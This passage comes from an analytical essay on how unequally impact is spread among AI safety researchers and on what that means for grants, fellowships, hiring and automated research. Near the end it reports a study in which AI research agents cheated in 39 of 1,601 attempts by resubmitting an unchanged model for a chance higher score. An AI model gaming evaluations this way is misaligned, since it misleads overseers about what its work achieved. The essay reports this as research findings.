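For a lognormal distribution, the answer also depends on the size of the field. The best of 600 people is typically about 2.94 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, and the best of 1,200 about 3.14. The difference, 0.21 before rounding, becomes a factor of 1.7 in impact when sigma is 2.56. The table compares several cases.

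| Distribution of results | Top 10 percent's share | Best of 1,200 compared with best of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, alpha 1.05 | 90% | 1.94 times |
| Lognormal, sigma 2.56 | 90% | 1.71 times |
| Power law, alpha 1.43 | 50% | 1.62 times |
| Lognormal, sigma 1.28 | 50% | 1.31 times |
| Power law, alpha 3 | 22% | 1.26 times |
| Lognormal, sigma 0.5 | 22% | 1.11 times |

When only the best result counts, inequality is a reason to add more people. The best of 1,200 researchers is barely better than the best of 600 if everyone's results are similar, but if results are extremely unequal, the next person could produce something far better than anything the field has seen. Nearly all newcomers still add nothing, since the 601st researcher has only a 1 in 601 chance of producing the best result.

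These calculations assume that newcomers come from the same distribution as everyone else and work independently. If the most able researchers join first or everyone tries similar ideas, the best result improves more slowly. Li, Lin and Wu noted that breakthroughs across science have grown more slowly than the number of scientists, so a near-doubling is probably too optimistic for science as a whole. Someone who certainly belongs to the bottom 90 percent has almost no chance of producing the best of 600 results.

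The benefit can also depend on how long research takes. Suppose every approach to a problem would succeed, but only after exactly 30 years. Starting more approaches wouldn't bring a solution sooner. If success could instead come at any time, with an average wait of 30 years for each approach, ten independent approaches would produce the first solution after three years on average. Most problems probably lie between these extremes. If each approach needs at least 10 years, followed by an unpredictable wait that averages 20, ten approaches would take 12 years on average and a hundred would take 10.2.

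### A few large grants or many small ones?

A funder who could pay for one more researcher could also give the money to someone who is already successful. The better choice depends on how much more each would produce with the money, not on how much each has produced so far.

Fortin and Currie tried to measure this with 374 Canadian researchers who received grants from the same council in 2002. They assumed that impact rises as funding to the power of b. If b is 1, a grant that is twice as large produces twice as much, so it makes no difference whether a funder splits the money. If b is below 1, two small grants produce more than one large one. These are their estimates of b:

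| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

An ecologist with twice the funding therefore had only about 31 percent more papers. The evidence for diminishing returns is weaker for total citations. None of the three estimates differed significantly from 1, so large grants may produce as many citations per dollar as small ones.

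Fortin and Currie also considered a funder who cares only about the best paper. The best paper of a researcher with twice the average grant could be expected to get 58 percent more citations than that of a researcher with an average grant. But it got 14 percent fewer than the more cited of two average-grant researchers' best papers. The two smaller grants also produced a total of highly cited papers that was 20 percent higher. As in the best-result calculation, a second researcher gives the funder another chance of an exceptional result.

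These estimates compare different people and don't come from an experiment. If the council gave larger grants to better researchers, some of their extra output came from ability, and money had even less effect than the estimates suggest. Researchers whose funding later rose didn't produce more on average. Those who had done well before mostly continued to do well whatever happened to their grants. So a funder can correctly identify a productive researcher and still gain little by giving them more money.

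Diminishing returns don't by themselves justify equal grants, though. Suppose a researcher's output equals ability times the square root of funding. A funder with a fixed budget gets the most total output when an extra dollar would add the same amount whoever received it, which happens when each grant is proportional to the square of the researcher's ability. Someone twice as able should get four times as much.

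Suppose the funder picks out a tenth of the field using a signal with a correlation of 0.5, and gives everyone within each group the same grant. In a 90/10 field, with equal funding, the researchers it picks would be on average nine times as productive as the others, so their grants should be 81 times as large. This would raise total output by 67 percent compared with equal grants. If the true top tenth produce only half of the output, the grants should be about ten times as large, and the gain is about 13 percent. The cost of choosing between applicants could use up much of that smaller gain.

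Other studies have found results similar to Fortin and Currie's. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, including 19 studies of how grant size relates to performance. In 17 of them, larger grants brought no benefit, did harm, or brought diminishing benefits above some size. The other two found that larger grants were associated with better results, but didn't check whether the benefits levelled off. Mongeon (2016) also found diminishing returns among 12,720 researchers in Quebec, and the best-funded didn't stand out for their output or impact.

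The amount of funding at which returns start to diminish varies widely. In one American study in the review, a laboratory's output rose only modestly with funding above about $250,000 to $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. In another, on mental health, returns in basic research diminished only above about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large. More than half of the papers they reviewed concern the United States and Canada, and nearly half cover medicine, so the thresholds may not apply to other countries or fields.

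Large grants might do less than funders hope, for several reasons. A professor with a very large group may become a manager with little time for research. Larger grants also seem to change the kind of work people do. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found that researchers with larger grants put more of the money into expanding their current projects, while those with smaller grants were more likely to explore new directions, possibly because a new project needs things that are hard to find quickly, such as a suitable postdoc.

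Small grants may therefore be especially good for finding new subjects. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* found that researchers in the life sciences and medicine produced more emerging topics when they had larger grants. But the smallest grants, including those for researchers without outstanding records, produced the most emerging topics per yen.

The case for large grants is strongest when the work can't be divided, as with building a telescope. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that many scientists can share an expensive facility. A few large grants also take less work to administer than many small ones. Funders have often moved toward larger grants. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* reports that the average grant in the largest programme of China's National Natural Science Foundation quadrupled from 0.18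 million yuan in 2001 to 0.72 million in 2020.

Most of these studies compare ways to divide money among people who already have research jobs. The Canadian grants, for example, paid for supplies, fieldwork and students. Adding a new researcher usually means paying a salary as well, which makes spreading the money less attractive. Suppose two people are equally able, each needs a salary of $100,000, and each person's output rises with the square root of the money they have left for research. With a budget of $400,000, two researchers produce 15 percent more than one. With $300,000 they produce the same amount as one, and with $250,000 they produce 18 percent less.

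## How is impact distributed among AI safety researchers?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how impact is distributed among AI safety researchers. The closest data, which cover conference papers, make it very unlikely that 10 percent of researchers write 90 percent of the papers. Several people with long experience in the field believe that a few researchers account for most of the progress. But these are personal judgments, and experienced researchers often disagree about which safety research is good.

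### How many AI safety researchers are there?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates that in 2025 the field had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and about 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. It lists 70 technical organisations and 49 others. The staff figure for each is an intuitive guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

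The total is probably too low. At the large AI companies, the author counted only teams that work on safety full-time, which leaves out people who sometimes work on it. One reader said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the author counted 30, and others named organisations the author had never heard of. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a discussion of an earlier estimate, the same author suspected that academia had grown faster than the new organisations, so the true number could be much higher.

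The 2025 version also raised the estimates for past years. A reader suggested that, if later versions do the same, the true figure for 2025 could be 50 to 100 percent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. But the revision came partly from a cruder method, which assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. This makes the estimates for early years too high and the estimated growth rate of 21 percent a year too low.

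There seems to be no newer count of the whole field, but there are partial figures. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at less than 5 percent of staff at five large AI companies, and less than 1 percent at one of them. Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

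Far more people pass through the field than work in it full-time. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. If the fellowships last three months on average, the fellows will do a combined 500 to 625 years of work, about as much as all the technical staff in the 2025 count did in a year. The top tenth's share of impact depends heavily on whether we include these fellows, as it does with scientists who publish once and leave.

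### How concentrated are the papers?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) has the closest thing to direct data. It used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI ethics here means work on fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems already do.

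These papers had 20,690 authors, 78 percent of whom wrote only one. Of the 9,634 authors who wrote only about safety, 87 percent wrote only one paper. This group is 16 times as large as the 600 full-time staff, so most of its members probably work mainly on something else.

Roytburg and Miller don't report what share of author credits belongs to the top tenth of authors, but their figures limit what it can be. The top tenth is 2,069 people. The other 18,621 have at least 21,116 credits, because 16,126 of them wrote one paper and the remaining 2,495 wrote at least two. To have 90 percent of all credits, the top tenth would need to average 92 papers each, and the average paper would need 33 authors. Their share is at most 34 percent if the average paper has five authors, and at most 45 percent if it has six.

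By this measure, the field is no more unequal than other sciences, where the top tenth of researchers usually write about half of the papers. But the data cover only six years and leave out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where AI safety researchers publish much of their work. They also don't measure how much each paper mattered.

Roytburg and Miller report that 5 percent of the papers they studied account for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics researchers. This resembles a steep Pareto split, but it shows only that few people link the two groups, not how useful work is distributed among researchers.

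Citations, votes on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical discussion of AI safety) or ratings by funders and mentors could also serve as measures of impact. Votes would favor people who post often and whose views are popular with the forum's readers. Ratings on a five-point scale can't show a 90/10 split even where one exists. If a funder gave a tenth of its researchers 5 and everyone else 1, the top tenth would have only 36 percent of the points.

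### What do people in the field believe?

One researcher who joined AI safety between about 2015 and 2020 used to think that the field's earliest members were lucky to be right about AI when most academics were wrong. The researcher now believes they were unusually able, and that the best thinkers in the field are still disproportionately people who joined very early. The researcher named eleven founders, but warned that the list was based on "fuzzy intuitions gained via gossip and other unreliable sources".

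Others in the same online discussion agreed that a small number of people produce most of the intellectual progress. One of them hosted about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023, and formed an impression of how well at least half of the attendees understood the central ideas of AI alignment. Only two met the host's standard.

Another participant thought luck explained more. About a dozen people who attended one college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, many more than from the university's other colleges. They probably heard about the field from each other. If people joined early because of exceptional judgment, we wouldn't expect so many to come from the same college.

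The researcher who listed the founders also suggested that their lead over later researchers may turn out to be much smaller if their ideas are wrong. People who create a way of thinking about a problem are usually the best at using it, so they will seem brilliant to everyone who has adopted it.

In a different forum discussion, a commenter claimed that 20 percent of alignment researchers create 80 percent of the value, but gave no data. The commenter also thought the field needs many people looking in different directions, because some of them will happen to look in the right place. If so, results could be very unequal even if nobody could have predicted who would succeed. The commenter worried that, in hiring, an evaluator who believes the 80/20 idea will assume that a stranger is probably in the bottom 80 percent and may dismiss them after a single mistake.

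The most specific estimate is several years old and compares groups rather than individuals. A researcher from the effective altruism community guessed that the community did about 70 percent of AI safety work, weighted by value. The researcher was replying to an article that counted researchers and argued that academics outside the community contribute a lot, even after discounting their contribution by 80 percent because they are mostly trying to solve other problems.

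The distribution depends almost entirely on how much to discount relevant work done without extreme risks in mind. One commenter thought such work might be only 10 percent less useful, but wouldn't have been very surprised if it were 98 percent less useful. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers are dedicated to AI safety, and each of the 100 produces 1 unit of impact before the discount is applied to the other 90.

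| Discount on the other 90 researchers' work | The ten dedicated researchers' share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 98% | 85% |

Impact in the field could therefore be distributed almost equally or close to 90/10, within the range that this one commenter found believable. If the community made up a tenth of the researchers, the estimate of 70 percent would require a discount of about 95 percent. These figures don't measure how unequally impact is distributed among the dedicated researchers.

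### Why is impact harder to judge than in physics?

Physicists can often test whether discoveries are right, and they have had decades to see which ones mattered. Much AI safety research is about AI systems more capable than today's, so nobody has yet seen whether it works. Even if those systems turn out to be safe, it may be hard to tell which research helped or whether they would have been safe without it.

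Researchers also disagree about which agendas, or lines of research, are worth pursuing. Suppose a field has ten agendas, with ten equally good people working on each, and only one agenda turns out to matter. Looking back, 10 percent of the researchers produced all the impact. But if nobody could tell beforehand which agenda would succeed, any ten people had an expected share of 10 percent. Someone who is certain that only their own agenda matters will see a field even more unequal than 90/10. People who are equally certain about one of the other nine agendas will see the same inequality, but with a different group in the top tenth.

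Safety and ethics researchers disagree about what counts as impact. According to Roytburg and Miller, some critics argue that work on existential risks, such as human extinction, takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers, in turn, find ethics researchers' recommendations too vague to build into a system. Most collaborations (83 percent) stay within one group. A panel of safety researchers would therefore probably choose a very different top tenth than a panel of ethics researchers would.

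Some safety work may have done harm. A household robot whose only goal is to minimise dust might throw away valuable objects because they are dusty, or rip open a couch cushion to reach the dust inside. Research that gives the robot better goals makes it safer, but also good enough to sell. Some people welcome this because it gives companies a commercial reason to work on safety. Others fear that it speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

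Such disputes matter most when they are about the most influential researchers. In the 90/10 field of 100 people, suppose that two of the top ten, whom everyone credits with 9 units of good each, did 9 units of harm each. The field's total impact would be 64 units instead of 100. If two of the other ninety had done as much harm as people credit them with good, the total would fall by less than half a unit.

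### How often do experts agree about safety research?

We can check how often experts agree about safety research, even though we can't compare their judgments with its true impact. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* because they needed human judgments to test whether AI models can judge research proposals.

1. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for safety research, three for each of 45 questions.
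2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four researchers worked on each question.
3. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and everyone revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

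Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely more than expected by chance. Agreement was no higher after the discussions, at 49 percent. But when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, members of the other pair agreed with that researcher 68 percent of the time.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores matched these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. Because these were fairly clear cases, a funder who asked two reviewers to compare typical proposals would get a result closer to the 53 percent than to the 77 percent.

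If scores follow a bell curve, 53 percent agreement implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two reviewers. If both reviewers judge the same underlying quality and make independent errors, each one's score has a correlation of about 0.3 with that quality. In a 90/10 field, a funder who chose a tenth of the researchers using one reviewer's scores would get about 30 percent of the impact. Averaging the scores of four independent reviewers would raise the correlation to about 0.54 and the funder's share to a little over half.

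This calculation may be too pessimistic. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Also, one AI system wrote all the proposals and filtered out weaker ones, so they may have been more alike than those a funder receives. But reviewers who trained in the same places may make the same mistakes, in which case averaging their scores would help less.

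More time would settle only some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and found that 17 percent of disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations, and 21 percent came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Researchers could still disagree for these last two reasons after reading a proposal carefully.

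The best AI model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time. The others scored between 41 and 60 percent. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, so most of the models did no better than chance. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

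A LessWrong reader objected that the researchers had discussed their choices and the models had not. One of the study's authors accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi reports that on a version of the test without a shortcut that models could use, scores have fallen with newer models, especially OpenAI's, and are now below chance. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so unless the low scores are just bad luck, the models tend to pick the proposals that the researchers rejected. Zvi suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy, since the "correct" answers are opinions.

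### How well do fellowships choose?

Fellowships already have to make such judgments. Many accept less than 3 percent of their applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and some accept fewer people than they have room for. The largest receive thousands of applications per round, so reviewers can spend very little time on each application. The results of even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later job performance.

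A process like this can be useful and still miss most of the talent. Suppose a fellowship accepts 3 percent of its applicants, its selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of applicants' potential output, and that output follows a lognormal distribution in which the top tenth of applicants have 90 percent of the total. The accepted applicants would then be about 12 times as productive on average as the rejected ones, but the rejected applicants would be so much more numerous that they would have 73 percent of the total potential output. The fellowship would reject the very best of 1,000 applicants about six times in ten. If the top tenth had only half of the potential output, the accepted applicants would be about four times as productive on average as the rejected ones, who would have 89 percent of the total.

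A rejected applicant may still get into another programme. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that two similar fellowships can have different criteria and suggests that they should share the names of promising applicants they reject.

The best-known results come from MATS, a fellowship in which established researchers mentor newcomers. MATS reports that 80 percent of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10 percent founded an organisation in the field. A summary of several programmes also suggests that around 80 percent of participants stay in the field, although its author gives several reasons to doubt this figure. MATS is unusually prestigious, and short or remote programmes may do worse.

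We can't assume that the 10 percent who became founders are the top tenth by impact, or that they produced 90 percent of it. Some of their organisations may achieve little, and some of the other alumni may do more important work as employees. To calculate the top tenth's share, we would need to know what each person achieved.

These results also don't show how good the selection was. People who beat 97 percent of other applicants might well have found jobs in AI safety without the fellowship, and some of those it rejected may have done just as well. It would be more informative to follow all applicants, including those rejected, and compare their later work with their original scores. A fellowship could also estimate its effect on people's careers by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, as researchers did with the Dutch early-career grants. Programmes with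 thousands of applicants are best placed to do both.

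## How many more researchers could AI safety use?

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the field needs a few exceptional researchers, thousands more researchers, or people with particular skills such as management. Each view is compatible with the belief that a tenth of the researchers produce most of the impact. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can recognise the best people early, and how much newcomers burden the people already in the field.

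### Should the field look only for the very best?

The researcher who listed the field's founders used to favour recruiting many people and hoping that some would do well. That researcher now tries to reach only the very best, for these reasons:

1. A few people do most of the important thinking, and they do it through ability more than luck.
2. Such people seldom need a softened message, or the reassurance that others have already joined.
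3. Recruiting everyone else therefore takes effort but rarely brings in anyone who can do the hardest work.

The second step is the weakest. The same researcher admits needing a lot of reassurance before joining. Someone else in the discussion said that none of the people they most respect had needed persuading, but we would see this even if many able people do need it, because those who didn't get it never joined. A third participant agreed that a few people make most of the progress but thought that very able people often lack confidence and that misinformed critics can easily put them off. Clear public explanations cost little, so the field can offer them to everyone and still be selective about whom it pays.

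Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that more researchers would help for a different reason. Soares has argued that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack", meaning that several of them together don't get much further than each would alone. If one person needs ten years to develop an idea that nobody else fully understands, nine assistants won't reduce that to one year. That delay matters a great deal if dangerous AI is only a few years away. But the nine could each work on a different idea instead, so adding them could still be useful. The claim also seems truer of theory than of experiments, which people can usually divide between them.

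Newcomers may even slow the best researchers down. When the field had about 150 full-time technical researchers, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that many of the people most likely to make progress were busy dealing with newcomers. Leading researchers had often told the commenter that their environment had become worse for research as more people joined who knew less about the problem.

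That complaint is partly about who does the supervising. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that people don't have to be great researchers to be great research managers. Suppose five researchers from the top tenth of a 90/10 field each spend eight hours a week on supervision that a manager could do. If each would produce 9 units in a 40-hour week of research, the manager frees up enough time for another 9 units, the output of one more top researcher. So the complaint supports hiring managers as much as it supports turning newcomers away.

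### Should it grow as fast as it can?

The commenter was replying to an essay that called for tens of thousands of researchers. Only about five people had worked on the problem full-time a decade earlier, so according to the essay, it was unsurprising that they hadn't solved it. The essay added that most scientific breakthroughs come after thousands of people have tried, and that nobody can predict which newcomer will have the crucial idea.

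Expanding a small field could still be a mistake. The commenter pointed out that a company with a hard technical problem usually gives it to its best people and supports them well, rather than assigning 10,000 employees to it.

More researchers bring more chances of a breakthrough only if they try different things. The commenter saw many new research groups but almost no new agendas, and thought that large groups tend towards conformity. Dependence on one funder may add to this. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that well over half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from a single foundation, Coefficient Giving.

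Suppose a field has ten agendas, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent. If the field doubles and the newcomers join the existing agendas, raising each one's chance to 7 percent, the overall chance rises to 52 percent. If they instead start ten new agendas as promising as the old ones, it rises to 64 percent. Even if each new agenda has only a 2 percent chance, the overall chance is 51 percent, almost the same as when everyone joins the old ones. A funder who wants growth to produce breakthroughs should therefore accept new agendas that look considerably worse than the established ones.

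The best people are hard to recognise early, which is a good reason for funders to accept more people than they would with perfect foresight. It isn't a reason to accept everyone, because even weak signals help funders choose.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the MATS fellowship, wants the field to be 10 to 100 times as large within eight years, which would require growth of 33 to 78 percent a year. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reports that the number of researchers deployed is growing by 25 percent a year, which would make the field only six times as large over the same period. Kidd argues that if growth attracts weaker applicants, fellowships and funders can keep their standards high.

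A commenter with long experience evaluating grants replied that standards are hard to maintain when more people want to get in, because some applicants will learn to imitate what evaluators look for, making the signals less reliable. The commenter thought the typical MATS fellow had become worse. Kidd answered that MATS had accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen. Neither trend settles the matter. We would also expect a lower acceptance rate if more people were gaming the process, and the ratings could have risen because more mentors now look mainly for skill in machine learning.

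In a pool where 10 percent of researchers produce 90 percent of the output, the tenth with the highest selection scores would produce 50 percent of the output if the correlation between the score and the logarithm of output were 0.5. If gaming reduced that correlation to 0.3, their share would fall to 30 percent.

### Which kinds of people are missing?

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Organisations had money and plenty of promising junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they mostly hired people who could work independently from the start. Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, they relied most on references from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate.

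The number of fellowships makes this shortage easy to believe. Between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows are expected in 2026. If each were supervised for three months, and only a tenth of the field's technical staff could supervise, each supervisor would have eight to ten fellows at a time. Spending two hours a week on each fellow would take up about half of a supervisor's working time.

Kidd similarly says in Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that some safety teams double or triple in size each year, so employers ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and whether they could soon manage others. One person on a safety team at the AI company Anthropic had 18 people reporting to them.

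MATS divides technical staff into three types. "Iterators" run experiments on an existing agenda, "connectors" create new agendas, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects. Employers mostly want iterators, but MATS thinks that training people who can set agendas may be worth more to the field. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed expect connectors to become more valuable within two years.

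The jobs that employers most want to fill may not be those where another person would add the most, because an employer hires for its own projects and has little reason to pay someone to start a rival organisation. MATS also calls its interview results a synthesis of impressions, hasn't checked how well its 2024 predictions turned out, and trains the people it says are in demand. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* supports many of the same conclusions but warns that it relies heavily on information from Kidd and MATS, so it isn't independent confirmation.

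Other sources show some signs of a shortage. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offers salaries of up to $503,000, yet its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it is short of talent rather than money. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, finds the same shortage in auditing. Some lawmakers want independent organisations to inspect AI companies, but too few people have the skills to do this work.

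The evidence on other roles is mixed:

- **Operations staff.** Vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good head of operations can allow an organisation to hire several more researchers.
- **Grantmakers.** Only 30 to 60 people worldwide give out AI safety grants, and they leave promising projects unfunded because they don't have time to assess them.
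- **Founders.** Kidd believes that the field undervalues them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence of a shortage, and no incubator that had reported one.

Some people blame the training programmes, which mostly select for research skill. One critic found more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers. An experienced hiring manager replied that technical people can learn to manage, while managers without a technical background often can't learn enough to set research priorities. If that is right, the field should still recruit many of its managers from among its researchers.

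The programmes have begun to add places for founders and senior people. MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026 and now runs three fellowships a year. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists new placements for senior people, including a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship for security professionals.

### Sixty newcomers in a field of 600

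We can compare these positions by adding 60 people to a field of 600 whose members produce an average of 1 unit of output. Suppose first that output follows a lognormal distribution and that the top tenth produce 90 percent of it.

If the newcomers are random draws from the same distribution, they add 60 units on average, or 10 percent. If they all belong to the bottom 90 percent, they add about 7 units, or 1 percent. Suppose instead that 600 people apply who are, as a group, like the current staff, and the field hires the 60 who score highest on a signal with a correlation of 0.5. These hires average 5 units each and raise total impact by 50 percent.

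The table also shows a less concentrated field, in which the top tenth of researchers produce half of the output. The supervision columns show how many hours a week the 60 researchers in the top tenth could each spend on supervision, if each supervised one newcomer, before this cancelled the whole gain.

| The 60 newcomers | Gain in a 90/10 field | Supervision that cancels it | Gain in a 50/10 field | Supervision that cancels it |
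|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 10% | 4.4 hours | 10% | 8 hours |
| All from the lower nine tenths | 1% | 0.5 hours | 6% | 4.4 hours |
| Best tenth of 600 applicants, correlation 0.3 | 30% | 14 hours | 18% | 15 hours |
| Best tenth of 600 applicants, correlation 0.5 | 50% | 22 hours | 26% | 21 hours |

A newcomer chosen with the better signal is worth 45 ordinary newcomers in the 90/10 field and about five in the milder one. If impact is less unequal than 90/10, choosing the best people therefore matters less, and the case for accepting ordinary ones is stronger.

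Even in the 90/10 field, taking only a handful of applicants is hard to justify. The six with the best signals would raise total impact by 15 percent, and the other 54 would add another 35 percent. About 156 of the 600 applicants are expected to produce more than the average current staff member. Stopping at six makes sense only if the other applicants are much worse than the current staff, or if each newcomer takes up a lot of a leading researcher's time.

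The case for adding many more people depends on the pool they are drawn from. If applicants are on average only a fifth as productive as current staff, the best tenth of them will be no more productive than those already there, and hiring 60 from that tenth will add 10 percent to output instead of 50. If duplicated work makes a field's output grow only with the square root of its effort, the gain from random newcomers falls from 10 to 5 percent, and the gain from the 60 selected with the better signal falls from 50 to 22 percent.

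The results for a group this small also depend heavily on luck. In the 90/10 field, members of the top 1 percent produce an average of 59 units each, about as much as we expect from 60 random newcomers combined. The chance that at least one of the 60 is in the top 1 percent is 45 percent. Because these rare people raise the average so much, a typical group of 60 would add only a little more than half of the expected 10 percent.

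The calculation adds up what each person produces, so it leaves out the argument for recruiting particular kinds of people. If a lack of supervision limits the field, ten more supervisors could be worth more than 60 more researchers of any quality.

### What if AI can do the research?

AI systems can now do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, five copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small AI model to behave better, tried them out and shared the results. They couldn't see the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that made the small model noticeably less capable.

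For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven, and the AI team took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the humans. Starting the AI systems from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The AI systems cost about $4 an hour each, not counting the computing power for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five AI systems working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with $1,200 for one person working for eight hours.

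The comparison favoured the AI systems, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas. The AI systems' best result was also chosen from about 150 methods per problem, while the humans supplied only about four. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 150 is typically 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four is only 1 above it. The AI systems could therefore have won even if their average idea was somewhat worse. But the number of attempts is also why they are useful, since nobody could afford to pay people to develop and test 150 methods for every problem.

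The study suggests that extra people would be less valuable if they mainly tested methods on problems that researchers can already measure. It doesn't show the same for people who find new problems or build the tests. The AI systems also didn't explore very widely. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach.

They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, according to Chen and colleagues, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance.

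Errors may be much harder to find in research without a clear test of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing work with mistakes that neither they nor humans notice. Developers would then be confident that a dangerous system was safe. AI models are also still worse than experienced researchers at predicting which research proposals other experts will prefer.

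This would make good judgment more valuable. Suppose a person checks 200 AI-written results, of which 20 are sound and 180 contain a serious error. If they approve all the sound results but miss one error in ten, they will also approve 18 flawed results, so nearly half of what they approve will be wrong. If they missed only one error in a hundred, they would approve about two flawed results. If AI produces thousands of results a year, the field could use many careful checkers, but careless ones might do more harm than good.

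MATS's interviewees already see something similar in programming. Senior engineers notice when AI has designed a program badly and correct it, while junior engineers often accept the design and have to rewrite the program later. Organisations expect to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research directions and direct AI systems, which raises the standard for newcomers.

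If organisations stop hiring juniors, though, they will have fewer senior people later. How much that matters depends on how soon AI can do senior people's work. Someone who needs five years of training before they can supervise others will be of little help as a supervisor if AI can do that job three years from now.

### Do AI tools help the best or the rest?

AI tools could also change how unequal a field is. Suppose they double the output of everyone in the lower nine tenths of a 90/10 field and leave the top tenth's output unchanged. The top tenth's share falls from 90 to 82 percent, and 60 newcomers from the lower nine tenths raise the total by 2 percent instead of 1. If the tools double only the top tenth's output, its share rises to 95 percent and the same newcomers add 0.6 percent. Random newcomers add 10 percent in either case.

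Several studies suggest that the tools help less established scientists most, at least with writing. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, compared social scientists whose abstracts began to use words typical of AI with similar colleagues whose abstracts didn't. By 2025, the first group was publishing 72 percent more papers. The gains were largest for early-career researchers and those from countries whose languages differ most from English. The average standing of the journals they published in rose by only about 1 percent.

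*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who used AI posted 36 to 60 percent more preprints, depending on the website. The increase was largest among authors with Asian names. AI-assisted writing is spreading fastest among less-cited and earlier-career scientists, according to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025).

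The size of these gains is doubtful, because researchers have to guess from the text who used AI. A detector that wrongly flags a small fraction of ordinary papers is most likely to flag someone in a year when they write many, which makes AI seem to have made them more productive. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes simulations and placebo tests that produced similar increases even when AI had no effect.

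*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) avoids this problem by using a randomised experiment. An AI assistant closed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people, but the experiment covered only one task, which was outside science.

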